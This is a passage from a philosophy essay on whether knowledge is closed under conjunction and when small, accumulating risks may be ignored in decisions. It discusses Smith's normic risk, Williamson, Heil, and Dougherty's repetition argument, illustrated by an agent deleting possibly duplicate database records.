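6. So the agent may ignore the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is not a duplicate.

That chance is about 63 percent. With 500 records, the conjunction (the claim that every record is a duplicate) was still more likely true than false, but from the 693rd record onward it is more likely false. The agent would be relying on an improbable claim only because it had inferred that claim from premises that were each nearly certain.

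The argument is related to the *preface paradox*, which Makinson introduced in 1965. An author has researched a long book carefully and is justified in believing each claim in it. She also has good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake, as long books do. If justified beliefs can always be combined into a single justified belief, she is justified in believing both that every claim in the book is true and that at least one is false, which is a contradiction.

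Smith points out in *Risky Belief* that the problem arises even without the second half of the paradox. In his example, he invites ten people to a party, and each promises to come. Given his evidence, each guest is 90 percent likely to attend, and the guests' plans are independent. He seems justified in believing of each guest that they will come. But the probability that all ten will come is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the belief that everyone will attend is about 65 percent likely to be false. That risk alone seems to show that he shouldn't believe everyone will attend. Smith is writing about justified belief, but philosophers use the same reasoning against closure for knowledge.

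Better evidence doesn't solve the problem. If 90 percent seems too low for justified belief, each guest could phone from the taxi, and Smith could invite more guests to offset the smaller chance of error about each one. Requiring certainty would block step 1 of the argument, but almost nobody is certain of anything they act on, so the permission would almost never apply.

### Giving up closure

The obvious response is to reject step 3. If knowledge requires a high probability, and conjunctions are less probable than their parts, a long enough conjunction will be too improbable to be known, even though the agent knows every part.

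Sharon and Spectre, in *Epistemic Closure Under Deductive Inference*, argue that rejecting multi-premise closure means giving up more than it appears to. Many philosophers who doubt multi-premise closure still accept that knowledge extends through *modus ponens*, the inference from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*". But modus ponens has two premises, and repeating it is enough to build any conjunction. The agent knows that record 1 is a duplicate and knows that record 2 is. It also knows, by logic alone, that if record 1 is a duplicate, then if record 2 is one too, both are. Modus ponens with the first record gives "if record 2 is a duplicate, both are". Modus ponens with the second gives "both are". The agent can add each further record in the same way, up to the thousandth. If it doesn't know the final conjunction, then at some point it applied modus ponens to things it knew and failed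 to gain knowledge.

This is a real drawback, because agents reason by modus ponens all the time. A program that knows it should delete duplicates and that a record is a duplicate infers that it should delete that record. But each inference can lower the probability only slightly. If two independent premises are each 99.9 percent probable, a conclusion that depends on both is about 99.8 percent probable. Someone who rejects closure can say that modus ponens nearly always extends knowledge over a short chain of inferences but stops being dependable over a long one. Sharon and Spectre are right that modus ponens no longer guarantees knowledge on this view, but most people would hesitate to trust a thousand-step inference anyway.

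Another response is to accept only *single-premise closure*, which applies to deductions from one known premise. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) argues that risk can build up even here. Although *q* is at least as probable as *p* when *p* entails *q*, even a competent thinker can make a mistake in the deduction, and that small risk adds to the small risk that the premise is false. She argues that if growing risk counts against closure for many premises, it also counts against single-premise closure.

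Tang (2018), in *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure*, replies with the story of Beth, an excellent logician. A rival has a chip implanted in Beth's brain that has a 90 percent chance of spoiling each deduction she starts. This time the chip doesn't activate, and she reasons as well as ever from a premise she knows to a conclusion that follows from it. Tang thinks that she knows the conclusion, even though she was very likely to go wrong. She was lucky to reason well, but once she had done so, it was not luck that her conclusion was true. The chance of a bad deduction therefore doesn't prevent a good one from producing knowledge.

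Tang's reply seems right about what Beth knows, but it leaves open whether Beth, if she learned about the chip, should rely on her conclusion before someone else had checked it. An agent at the end of a long calculation faces a similar question, since it can't simply assume that every step was correct.

Rejecting closure also doesn't rule out making all 1,000 deletions. Each deletion relies only on the premise that the record in question is a duplicate, so the agent may make them all without knowing that they are all correct. Closure matters when a decision depends on the records together, such as whether to pay for a backup of the whole batch. The agent may treat the backup as useless if it knows that all 1,000 records are duplicates, but without closure, knowing this of each record doesn't guarantee knowing it of all of them together.

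Even when it considers the backup, the agent might not need the conjunction that all 1,000 records are duplicates. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, holds that someone who uses a premise they know is immune to one criticism, that the premise might be false. He distinguishes an individual version of this idea, on which an inquirer may take for granted each thing they know, from a collective version, on which they may take all of those things for granted in the same inquiry. He accepts the collective version. An agent that takes all 1,000 premises for granted while considering a backup will find that the backup has nothing to protect, even if it never concludes that the conjunction is true. Anyone who gives up closure to avoid that result must also give up the collective version.

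### Keeping closure

In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) thinks that closure is worth keeping because deduction extends knowledge, as it does throughout mathematics. Sharon and Spectre state the problem he faces in terms of physical chance. In their example, many independent future events each have a high chance of happening. Someone knows of each event that it will happen, and deduces that they all will, although the chance of this is low. Three claims then can't all be true: that the person knows each premise, that closure holds, and that nobody can know a proposition that has a low chance of being true. Williamson rejects the third.

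Williamson doesn't measure knowledge by chance. On his theory, a belief amounts to knowledge only if it is *safe*, meaning that it couldn't easily have been false. It has to be true in every possible situation close to the actual one. A freak event can have some physical chance of happening even if it doesn't happen in any close situation. If each of 1,000 propositions is true in all the close situations, so is their conjunction, and the same would hold for a million. Williamson also identifies a person's evidence with what they know, so anything they know has an epistemic probability of 1, as does any conjunction of things they know.

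Sharon and Spectre test this with an example adapted from Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio. Quantum mechanics gives every dropped marble a tiny chance of passing straight through the floor. Suppose so many marbles are dropped that at least one will quite probably pass through, but in fact none does. Consider someone who has only the information about the chances. If this person doesn't know in advance that no marble will pass through, then on Williamson's theory the belief about at least one particular marble must be unsafe, yet nothing distinguishes any marble from the others. If the person does know it, they know something improbable, with no evidence except the chances that make it improbable.

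The deletions challenge the theory in a different way because they involve no physical chances. If the agent knows that record 212 is a duplicate, then by Williamson's definition its epistemic chance of error is zero, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 can only be the rate at which evidence of that sort misleads. On a night when the agent knows all 1,000 premises, its total risk is also zero, so it has no small chance of error to ignore.

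But nobody can know something false. If evidence of this sort misleads once in 1,000 times, about 63 percent of such nights include at least one record that isn't a duplicate, and the agent doesn't know that such a record is a duplicate. Step 1 of the argument fails on those nights, so closure never leads the agent from knowledge to a false conclusion. However, the agent can't tell those nights from the others, so it can't tell when it lacks permission to delete a record. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that an agent in this position broke the rule but may have an excuse. That seems a fair assessment afterwards, but it doesn't help the agent decide at the start of the night whether to buy a backup.

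Williamson (2014) returns to this gap in work on *improbable knowing*, in which someone knows a proposition even though, on their own evidence, they probably don't know it. He suggests that overlooking this possibility makes the case against closure look stronger than it is. On an error-free night, the agent might know that all 1,000 records are duplicates and also have strong grounds to doubt that it knows this. If so, it should buy a cheap backup, but a permission to rely on what it knows would give it no reason to buy one.

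Smith defends closure for justified belief on different grounds. He asks how anyone could follow the advice to believe that each guest will come while not believing that they all will. Suppose a host sets ten places at the table. An observer could explain this by ten separate beliefs or by one belief about all ten guests, and Smith thinks there is no difference between them in a case like this. The host would also have to avoid believing that everyone in any group of seven or more guests will come, because each such group has less than an even chance of turning up complete, and there are 176 of them. The only sure way to follow the advice would be to stop believing that four of the guests will come, even though they are just as reliable as the other six. Smith concludes that a person can be justified in believing something that is probably false.

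Smith grants that believing a conjunction sometimes takes a further step beyond believing its parts. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street ran roughly east to west, that a railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. When he put these beliefs together, he gave up the first two. A program that handles each record in a separate session might likewise have 1,000 beliefs about individual records and no belief about the batch. But Smith needs only some cases in which believing the parts already amounts to believing the whole. In those cases, the low probability of the whole can't make believing it unjustified while believing each part is justified.

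Smith also applies the argument to action. A careful judge convicts 100 defendants in her career, each on evidence that makes guilt 98 percent likely. If the cases are independent, there is about an 87 percent chance that she has convicted someone innocent. Smith argues that the judge hasn't acted unjustly, because nobody can single out a conviction to overturn, and it makes no sense to approve of each conviction but condemn all 100 together.

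This is a persuasive reason not to blame the judge, but it doesn't show that anyone may ignore the 87 percent. A government that learned of the figure could sensibly fund a body to review convictions when new evidence appears, without accusing her of anything. The deleting agent can likewise be blameless about each record and still have a good reason to protect the batch. Smith has another defense of small risks, based on normality, that doesn't rely on this comparison.

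### High stakes

The objections so far to relying on knowledge have needed many premises, but one can be enough if an error would be terrible. *How to act on what you know* (Heil 2024) discusses a case from Reed in which a researcher is studying how stress affects memory. A participant who knows Roman history well earns a jelly bean for each right answer, gets an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one, and faces no penalty for staying silent. The first question is when Julius Caesar was born. The participant knows, confidently but without absolute certainty, that it was in 100 BC, yet answering seems foolish.

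Heil sets the value of the jelly bean at 1 and the shock at −1,000. If knowledge gives the answer a probability of 1, answering is worth 1 and silence is worth 0, so the participant should speak. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, answering is worth 0.999 − 1, or −0.001, so silence is very slightly better. A less certain participant would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

Fantl and McGrath would say that the participant doesn't know when Caesar was born, at least not while the researcher is waiting for an answer. In an example that Littlejohn takes from their book, two people overhear that a train is the express. For one, taking the slow train would be a minor inconvenience. The other has to pay his bookmaker on time or lose a finger. The first may board without checking, but the second ought to check. Since knowledge would entitle either of them to board without checking, the second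 doesn't know that the train is the express, although both have the same evidence.

On this view, how much someone needs the truth affects whether they know it. Littlejohn finds that hard to accept because it seems to allow a person to say that Ben probably knows where Audrey is if you only want to have coffee with her, but is less likely to know if you have to save her from ninjas. Weatherson, who also lets interests affect knowledge, accepts that this kind of remark can be true. He replies that the objection would count against any theory on which knowledge is more than rational true belief. He also thinks long odds matter, rather than high stakes as such. For example, he knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one.

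### Testing the stakes reply against repetition

If higher stakes can make an agent lose knowledge, the agent might lose it before the total risk becomes too large. Hawthorne and Stanley make this testable with a version of Fantl and McGrath's principle, on which an agent that knows *p* should prefer one option to another exactly when it would prefer that option assuming *p* is true. So if assuming *p* changes the right choice, the agent doesn't know *p*.

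Suppose first that each wrong deletion costs $100 and doesn't affect the other records. A perfect check on one record would save 0.001 × $100, or 10 cents, on average. If the check costs 20 cents, the agent should skip it, just as it should if it assumes that the record is a duplicate. Its knowledge therefore passes the test, whether there are ten records or 10,000. Weatherson's version gives the same result, because the agent risks $100 to gain 50 cents on each record however long the list is.

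The calculation is different if one error ruins the whole task. Suppose each record adds $1 to the value of a cleaned database, but a single wrong deletion makes the database worthless. The longer the list, the more money a wrong deletion can lose. Checking one record and no others helps only if that record is wrong and all the others are right, so the check is worth 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ × $*n* for a list of *n* records.

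| Records | Value of one check, separate losses | Value of one check, one error ruins the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| 100 | 10 cents | 9 cents |
| 500 | 10 cents | 30 cents |
| 1,000 | 10 cents | 37 cents |
| 3,000 | 10 cents | 15 cents |

With 500 or 1,000 records, the 20-cent check is worth buying. It would be a waste of money on the assumption that the record is a duplicate, so the agent doesn't know that it is one. The same goes for every other record on the list. The agent can therefore no longer rely on the records being duplicates and has to weigh the risk, which is the right result. But this is a strange way to lose knowledge. If the agent learns halfway through the night that one error would ruin everything, it stops knowing facts about 500 customers without learning anything new about them.

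With 3,000 records, the test gives the wrong result. One check is worth only 15 cents, because there is a 95 percent chance that some record will ruin the task, and checking one is unlikely to save it. The agent again has no reason to check any single record, so the test gives no reason to deny that it knows each of them. But checking all 3,000 would cost $600 and save about $2,850 on average. Making the task longer has therefore allowed the agent to ignore the risk again, when doing so is most expensive. The test goes wrong because it values each check on the assumption that the agent makes no others. If the agent were going to check the other 2,999 records anyway, the last check would be worth $3.

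The stakes reply also fails to preserve closure. Hawthorne and Stanley show this with an act that may incur two fines of £10, one under each of two laws. The agent is 90 percent confident that each law is in force and 80 percent confident that both are, so the expected fines are £18. If the act is worth £19, the agent should go ahead. If it assumes that a particular one of the laws is in force, the expected fines rise to about £18.89, and it should still go ahead. If it assumes that both are in force, they rise to £20, and it shouldn't. By Fantl and McGrath's test, the agent can know each of the two facts and fail to know their conjunction, even after deducing it.

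The same reasoning applies to the backup for the 1,000 deletions when each error causes a separate loss. The agent can expect one error, costing $100, so a $10 backup is worth buying. Assuming that record 212 is a duplicate lowers the expected loss by only 10 cents, so the backup is still worth buying. It becomes useless only if the agent assumes that all 1,000 records are duplicates. The agent may therefore keep relying on each premise, but it still has to buy the backup because it doesn't know the conjunction. This combination is sensible, but anyone who adopts it gives up both closure and the idea that knowledge is independent of the stakes.

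### Relying without ignoring

Heil wants to say that the participant knows Caesar's birth date but should still stay silent. Williamson and Schulz propose that when the stakes are high, an agent should rely only on its most secure knowledge. Heil objects that this treats all the premises of a decision alike. In his example, Ronda must choose between a beautiful campsite and a dull one near home. She packed 100 small items last night while she was tired, and for each item she knows, but only just, that she packed it. She knows with more confidence that the cat feeder is on. Because the cat's life is at stake, the proposal requires her to apply the strict standard to everything, including the coffee and her daughter's toy deer. On Heil's figures, the dull site then scores higher, 550 to 400. He thinks she should clearly choose the beautiful one, since a few missing items would hardly matter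 and the feeder is very probably on.

His own proposal distinguishes two ways of relying on something. Someone watering plants on a balcony relies on a moisture gauge as if it couldn't be wrong. A pilot landing an old plane in fog relies on the altimeter too, but she watches for signs that it has failed and keeps a second one on her phone. Heil calls the pilot's attitude *fallible reliance*. Knowledge permits the gardener's attitude when the stakes are low and the pilot's when they are high. Formally, the agent divides its confidence between *p* and not-*p*, with a weight *μ* on *p*:

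P(outcome) = *μ* · P(outcome | *p*) + (1 − *μ*) · P(outcome | not-*p*)

When the stakes are low, *μ* is 1 and the agent gives no weight to the possibility of error, but the agent can set *μ* below 1 when the stakes are high. Enough weight on the possibility of error will keep the participant silent.

This fits how careful people behave. It also means that knowing something permits an agent to ignore the chance of error only when the stakes are low. The pilot knows her altitude and still takes the chance of error into account, as expected utility theory would have her do. Repetition makes it hard to say which stakes are low. Each of the 1,000 deletions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100, which is arguably like the gardener's situation. The whole batch has an expected loss of $100 and a 63 percent chance of destroying at least one real customer's only record, which is closer to the pilot's.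 Heil's rule depends on the stakes of the agent's current reasoning, so an agent that reasons about one record at a time can rely on every premise, as the gardener does.

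## Normality: a kind of risk that does not add up

If an agent deletes a real customer's only record, we can ask how likely the mistake was and how much explanation it needs. These are separate questions, because an unlikely event doesn't always need much explanation. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of a bus ride that wouldn't normally take more than 20 minutes. If it takes longer, something must have interfered, such as a breakdown or roadworks. It is also unusual for a poker player with three of a kind to lose to a better hand, but nothing has to go wrong for that to happen.

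An outcome is *abnormal*, in Smith's sense, to the degree that it would need a special explanation, given the agent's evidence. The more abnormal it is, the lower its normic risk. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) introduced this conception of risk and argued for keeping it alongside the usual one based on probability. Normic risk offers another ground for the permission to ignore an error in deliberation, namely that the error would be abnormal enough.

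### The death lottery

Smith moves away from probability because of the *lottery problem*. He would drive to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, although the drive might kill someone. Suppose he could instead get the painkillers by drawing a ticket from a barrel with one marked ticket and a great many blank ones. If he draws the marked ticket, an innocent person dies. With enough blank tickets, the draw is less likely to kill anyone than the drive is, so any probability threshold that lets him ignore the risk of the drive also lets him ignore the risk of the draw. If the painkillers from the lottery cost slightly less, the threshold rule requires him to choose the lottery.

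Smith wouldn't choose a lottery in which drawing the one marked ticket kills someone, however many tickets there were, because some ticket has to come out and it could just as easily be the marked one as any other. For a drive to kill someone, the brakes would have to fail, the driver lose consciousness, or a pedestrian run in front of the car. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) describes a person who takes a revolver at random from a huge pile containing a single bullet, aims at someone's head and pulls the trigger. A bystander could permissibly use force to prevent this, and the shooter has wronged the victim even if the gun doesn't fire.

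The reaction to these cases may partly come from the shooter's aim, or from the deliberate arrangement of a lottery with a death in it. Smith's example in *How to Model Lexical Priority* mostly avoids this. An agent wants to relieve a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of 10 million that look the same, one of which is poisoned. Giving the friend a pill has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing them, the same chance Smith assumes for the drive. Giving the pill still seems worse than driving, but the difference is probably smaller than with the lottery, so normality may explain only part of the original contrast.

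### How abnormality combines

Smith measures abnormality in whole numbers. The most normal propositions have degree 0, the next most normal have degree 1, and so on. He writes the degree of a proposition *X* as ab(*X*) and gives three rules:

- ab(*X*) = 0 if *X* is certain on the evidence.
- ab(*X*) = ∞ if *X* is impossible.
- ab(*X* or *Y*) = the smaller of ab(*X*) and ab(*Y*).

The third rule makes normic risk different from probability. Smith reasons that "*X* or *Y*" needs only as much explanation as whichever of the two needs less, because it can be true only if at least one of them is. So a disjunction can't be more normal than its most normal part, though it can be more probable than any of its parts. Smith avoids the disjunction problem this way, because if an agent must consider an outcome, the agent must also consider at least one of its parts, however the outcome is divided.

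The third rule also applies to lotteries. One of the tickets must be drawn, so the disjunction of all the possible results has degree 0. By the rule, at least one result then has degree 0, and if all the results are equally normal, they all do, however many tickets there are.

Abnormality does build up when several things go wrong together. The degree of abnormality of *X* given *Y* is ab(*X* and *Y*) − ab(*Y*), so if *Y* makes no difference to how abnormal *X* is, the degree of both happening is the sum of their separate degrees. So an outcome with two unrelated errors, each of degree 1, has degree 2.

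Under Smith's decision rule, *normic de minimis expected utility theory*, the agent discards every outcome whose degree of abnormality, given the action, is above a threshold, then weighs the remaining outcomes by probability, as it would under a probability threshold. The rule discards a death on the drive but keeps a death in the lottery, which counts in proportion to its probability. This may not be enough to rule out the lottery. If a death is as bad as losing $10 million and there are 10 billion tickets, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent, and slightly cheaper painkillers could still make the lottery the better choice. The rule firmly excludes the lottery only for people who think a death is infinitely worse than a headache, which is the view Smith wants his theory to accommodate.

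### Sequences of any length

Suppose the agent has found the same order history in both copies of each of the 500 records. A wrong deletion would then need an explanation, perhaps that a clerk once pasted one customer's orders into another customer's file. Suppose also that each such error has degree 2 and the threshold is 1. "At least one of the 500 deletions is wrong" is a disjunction of 500 errors, each of degree 2, so it also has degree 2, and the agent may ignore it. The degree would be the same for any number of deletions. With 10,000 records, the chance of finishing without an error is about 1 in 22,000, and the agent may still plan as if it were certain to make no errors.

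The result changes if each error is barely abnormal enough to count. The table assumes that a correct deletion is worth 50 cents, a wrong one costs $1,000, and the errors are unrelated.

| Degree of each error | Nights the agent counts (threshold 1) | Value of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of them | −$250 |
| 1 | Those with no error or one error | −$84 |
| 2 | Those with no error | +$250 |

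In the middle row, the agent considers the possibility of one error but never of two, so it never expects to lose more than one customer, however long the list is. It rightly rejects 500 deletions. But it values 2,000 deletions at about plus $333, although their ordinary expected value is about minus $1,001. Past 1,002 records, the gains from correct deletions outweigh the one loss it considers.

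Smith accepts both conceptions of risk, so he can say that the total risk is high in terms of probability, at 39.4 percent, but low in terms of normality. He also points out in his 2026 paper that a full description of a world in which everything goes as expected is extremely improbable because it includes so many facts, although none of them is surprising. An error-free night is similar, since it consists of 500 unremarkable successes.

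A large number of attempts seems to explain why an error happened somewhere without explaining any particular error. If someone asks why there was a fatal road accident yesterday, we can fairly answer that people made 35 million trips and that, on the estimate by Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 3.5 million is fatal. Smith's third rule does not allow this kind of explanation. If it is normal for one of the 35 million trips to end in a death, then it is normal for at least one particular trip to end in a death. And if the trips are all alike, a death is normal on every one of them, including the drive to the pharmacy. To keep his contrast with the lottery, Smith would have to say that even a single death in 35 million trips is abnormal, or that the trips are not alike.

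The second answer is more believable. Some drivers are drunk or half asleep, and a death on one of their trips would need little explanation, so a death somewhere needs little explanation either. An accident on a careful driver's trip can still be highly abnormal. Errors may also be more normal for some deletions than for others. If the agent matched record 340 by surname alone, an error somewhere in the batch is as normal as an error about record 340. Longer lists are more likely to include a record like this, so the length of a sequence can affect normic risk indirectly. The agent can lower the normic risk of the whole batch by checking its weakest record, even though checking one record in 500 hardly changes the total probability of error.

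### When the errors are random draws

Now suppose the agent's only evidence is that 999 in every 1,000 records with a matching name and postcode are duplicates. A wrong deletion needs no more explanation than the losing poker hand, because the record was one of the exceptions. The error has degree 0, and the agent must consider it even when deleting a single record, and even if the chance of error were 1 in a billion.

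The agent can take the possible error into account and still delete the record. If a wrong deletion costs $100, it should go ahead, as expected utility theory recommends. But it is no longer permitted to ignore any possible error, so it can't stretch such a permission too far by relying on it repeatedly.

The formal rules don't determine which description of the deletions is correct. Smith's proof about lotteries assumes that one of the results is guaranteed to happen, but nothing guarantees an error among 500 independent deletions. One way to decide is to check whether past mistakes each had a traceable cause. If they did, further mistakes are arguably abnormal, whereas mistakes that look random are more like lottery results. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that the distinction is so clear, because traffic also fluctuates at random and Smith seems to treat any resulting delay as abnormal in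 his bus example.

Learning that some error has occurred can turn abnormal errors into normal ones. Suppose an audit the next morning shows that at least one of the 500 deletions was wrong, but not which one. If each error has degree 2, so does "at least one error", and the degree of an error about record 212, given the audit, is 2 − 2 = 0. The same holds for every other record. The agent could ignore all these errors during the night, but it may not ignore any of them when deciding what to restore, even though the probability of an error about record 212 has risen only from 0.1 percent to about 0.25 percent.

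An agent that uses a probability threshold may also have to reconsider risks it had excluded. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith considers an act with three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 99 percent, 0.99 percent and 0.01 percent. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the agent ignores the third. If it learns that the first won't happen, the third becomes 1 percent likely and the agent can no longer ignore it.

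### Twenty roof supports

Smith ends his paper with a problem for his own theory. The roof of an earthquake-damaged building rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, and its failure would be both improbable and abnormal. If each has, say, an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 33 percent. On his theory, though, a collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, so someone thinking of moving in may be allowed to ignore that risk.

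A stricter threshold would bring the collapse back into consideration, but Smith admits that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason for being stricter in this case. He accepts elsewhere that a threshold may depend on the moral stakes and on how much time the agent has. That doesn't obviously help, because a life is also at stake on the drive to the pharmacy, and Smith leaves the problem open.

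Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, think the normic account is wrong to hold that risks don't add up. The account validates what they call *checklist reasoning*, which is concluding that the risk of *p* or *q* is low because the risk of *p* is low and the risk of *q* is low. Their counterexample is a pair of bets on a die. Jani has to buy someone a burger if the die lands on 6, and Leinonen has to buy one if it lands on 5 or 6. Leinonen is clearly at greater risk, but their normic risks are the same because all six results are equally normal. On Hirvelä and Paterson's own theory, each possible world has a risk value, which is higher the more similar the world is to the actual one. These values sum to 1, and the risk of a proposition is the sum of the values of the worlds where it is true, so small risks can accumulate. They allow people to ignore small risks only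 for convenience. For example, a law firm may save effort by assessing only some of the known risks of taking on a client, but its assessment will be worse.

Smith responds by extending his scale. Originally, any perfectly normal outcome had the maximum risk, so "heads" was as risky as "heads or tails". Now an outcome that would need an explanation if it *didn't* happen ranks higher, and lottery results fall in the middle. He still counts a middling risk of death as very high. But both dice bets are in the middle of the new scale, and 500 abnormal errors together are still only as risky as one. Smith says this failure to add up is, in one sense, integral to the theory.

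The dice bets are a weaker objection to the decision rule than to normic risk as a general account of risk. Since every roll is normal, the rule includes them all and weighs Jani's loss at one in six and Leinonen's at one in three. In the roof case, the rule excludes the collapse before the agent considers its probability.

### Lundgren and Stefánsson's three objections

In 2023, Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections to the normic rule. The first, their dominance argument, is that the rule can rank the two playground paints as equally good, as a probability threshold can. Smith notes that this objection applies to every rule that ignores small risks, and he offers two replies. He could accept the result, because if an agent may ignore the only state in which two options differ, it may treat them as equal. Or he could use ordinary expected utility to break ties, so that the agent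 would never choose the worse paint.

The second objection is that the rule lets people ignore risks that are easy to deal with. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, for example, are abnormal conditions with effective treatments. Smith answers that abnormality depends on evidence. If a patient has symptoms, the absence of disease would leave them unexplained, so the disease may no longer be abnormal enough to ignore. Early Lyme disease is a harder case because it may have no symptoms. Smith imagines booking a trip abroad when he has no rash, no fever and no known tick bite, and he thinks he is allowed to ignore the possibility that he has the disease. He could still take it into account, since his theory also lets an agent choose by ordinary expected utility.

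This is reasonable for one traveller, but it doesn't answer the point about cost. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $100 and a $10 backup would protect all 500 records. The backup saves about $50 on average. If each error is abnormal enough to ignore, the backup is a waste of $10 under the normic rule, and a tie-breaker doesn't help because the options aren't tied. The agent may follow expected utility instead and buy the backup, but Smith's theory gives it no reason to prefer that method.

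The third objection concerns harms that are more severe the more abnormal they are. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is an extreme level of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith replies that a low average level doesn't by itself make a high level abnormal. But if a sample had passed a thorough test, a high level would need explaining, and a builder might be allowed to ignore that possibility.

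He agrees that his theory lets people ignore some catastrophes, and he thinks it should. Suppose he is choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. On that route he is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car and so indirectly cause a nuclear war. If he counts this risk, it could outweigh distance and prices, which are what the choice should depend on. The example is convincing, but a war caused in this way would be extraordinarily improbable as well as abnormal, so the example does not support ignoring an abnormal harm with a probability of 39.4 percent.

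### Limiting the probability of what the agent ignores

Smith rejects the obvious fix, which is to let an agent ignore an outcome only if it is both abnormal and improbable. In the roof example, the disjunction problem would return, because an agent could list the many precise ways the roof might collapse and ignore each of them.

But his argument works only if the agent compares each outcome's probability with the limit separately. The agent could instead add up the probabilities of all the abnormal outcomes it wants to ignore, and ignore none of them if the sum is above 1 percent. Dividing an abnormal outcome into smaller parts doesn't change the sum. The agent would then have to consider both the 33 percent chance of a collapse and the 39.4 percent chance of a wrong deletion. It could still ignore the errors in a batch of ten, whose total risk is just under 1 percent, if they are abnormal.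 It could never ignore a death in the lottery, because the marked ticket is as normal as the others.

This would keep the most attractive part of Smith's theory, that a low probability alone doesn't make a risk ignorable, but give up the part that extends the permission to sequences of any length. As with tail discounting, though, an unrelated risk could use up the whole allowance, and an agent that considers the records one at a time could still ignore every error on the list.

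## Judging each act or the whole sequence

An agent that deletes 500 records one after another can judge each deletion without considering the others, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. When it reaches record 400, there is about a 33 percent chance that at least one of its 399 earlier deletions was wrong, but nothing it does now can change whether they were. Deleting record 400 carries the same 1 in 1,000 chance of error as deleting record 1 did and brings the same 50 cents, so if the first deletion was acceptable, this one seems acceptable too.

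Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, defends this reasoning with an everyday example. Someone leaves the house on a Tuesday and wonders whether the gas is still on. Dougherty thinks that whether to go back depends on Tuesday's risk and inconvenience, not on what the person did last week or will do next week. Dougherty therefore rejects theview that walking on is fine this once but wouldn't be fine as a habit, on the grounds that one day the gas will be on.

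Dougherty adds that if all the conveniences together are not worth all the risks, then no single convenience is worth its own risk, assuming that each convenience is worth the same. So an agent can judge each act separately and still be very cautious. If a wrong deletion costs $1,000, for instance, an agent that weighs the records one at a time will delete none of them. The problem arises when the agent also ignores the small chance of error in each act, because then it never considers the risk at all.

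Dougherty makes an exception for risks that affect one another. In his example, children are leaving a sinking ship, and a small, fast lifeboat has a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking with one child aboard. Each further child doubles that chance. Suppose that sparing a child a miserable day in a slower, safer boat justifies only a risk below 1 in 30 million. Two children may take the fast boat, at a risk of 1 in 50 million. A third would raise the risk to 1 in 25 million and has to take the slow boat, although that child could have taken the fast one if it had been empty.

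### When the first error does all the damage

Even if the errors are independent, the expected cost of one deletion can depend on the others. Suppose a regulator fines the company $50,000 if the agent destroys any real customer's record, and charges nothing extra for further ones. One deletion on its own adds 0.001 × $50,000, or $50, to the expected loss. If the agent also makes the other 499, this deletion affects whether the company is fined only when all the others are correct. It therefore adds 0.999⁴⁹⁹ × $50, or about $30, to the expected loss.

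| Other deletions the agent makes | Expected loss that one more adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 |
| 99 | $45.28 |
| 499 | $30.35 |
| 999 | $18.40 |
| 4,999 | $0.34 |

The riskier a plan already is, the less risk each step seems to add. Suppose each deletion saves the company $35. On its own, a deletion loses $15 on average, so the agent shouldn't make it. But if the agent assumes it will make the other 499, each deletion appears to gain almost $5 on average. The whole batch saves $17,500 and costs about $19,700 in expected fines, so it loses roughly $2,200. An agent that judges each deletion by assuming all the others can therefore approve every step of a plan it shouldn't have started.

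So earlier deletions do affect the decision. An agent that has already made 357 should carry on, because the next one adds slightly less than $35 to the expected fine. That is the correct decision at that point, but it means that a bad start gives the agent a reason to continue. To avoid this, the agent has to consider the whole plan before the first deletion. Doing so doesn't always make the agent more cautious. With a single fixed fine, a batch of 763 records or more is worth running, because the savings keep growing while the fine stays the same.

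### The repetition argument

Parfit's exception for chances that someone takes a very large number of times is an early statement of the case for judging sequences. The large numbers, he writes, "roughly cancel out the smallness of the chance". In later work he also puts small effects "under the moral microscope", as Dougherty reports, by imagining that everyone acts in the same way. Dougherty gets a similar magnification by imagining that one person takes the same risk again and again. He uses this to argue that two attractive principles are inconsistent:

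- *Many-Few*: other things being equal, you may not give small benefits to many people rather than save someone else's life.
- *Risk Tolerance*: other things being equal, you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit.

The first explains why someone with enough fuel to reach only one of two islands should save Jones's life on one rather than cure a billion headaches on the other. The second explains why people may drive a friend to the airport or serve a guest raw fish.

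Dougherty then imagines a victim who has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save the victim's life but leaves them with a headache. Another cures the headache too, but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing, in which case the victim dies. In a slightly shortened form, his argument is:

1. You may give one victim the chancy antidote.
2. If you may give it to one victim, you may give it to any sequence of victims in the same position.
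3. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one victim in every billion will die and the others will lose their headaches.
4. So you may make that result nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life.

The conclusion contradicts Many-Few, and the first step follows from Risk Tolerance. Dougherty doesn't say which principle to give up. The philosopher Norcross had earlier used a similar argument to show that enough headaches can outweigh a death, but his version, unlike Dougherty's, assumes that outcomes can be ranked from better to worse, which some opponents reject.

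The deletions involve only epistemic chances, but separating these from physical chances doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Dougherty argues that people are to blame for taking a risk on their evidence whenever it would be wrong to take a physical risk of the same size. Someone who rejects Risk Tolerance for physical chances would then have to blame ordinary drivers even if the outcome of every trip were already fixed. Dougherty's principle seems right for the deletions, since an agent can't excuse a reckless deletion by pointing out that the facts about the record were already settled.

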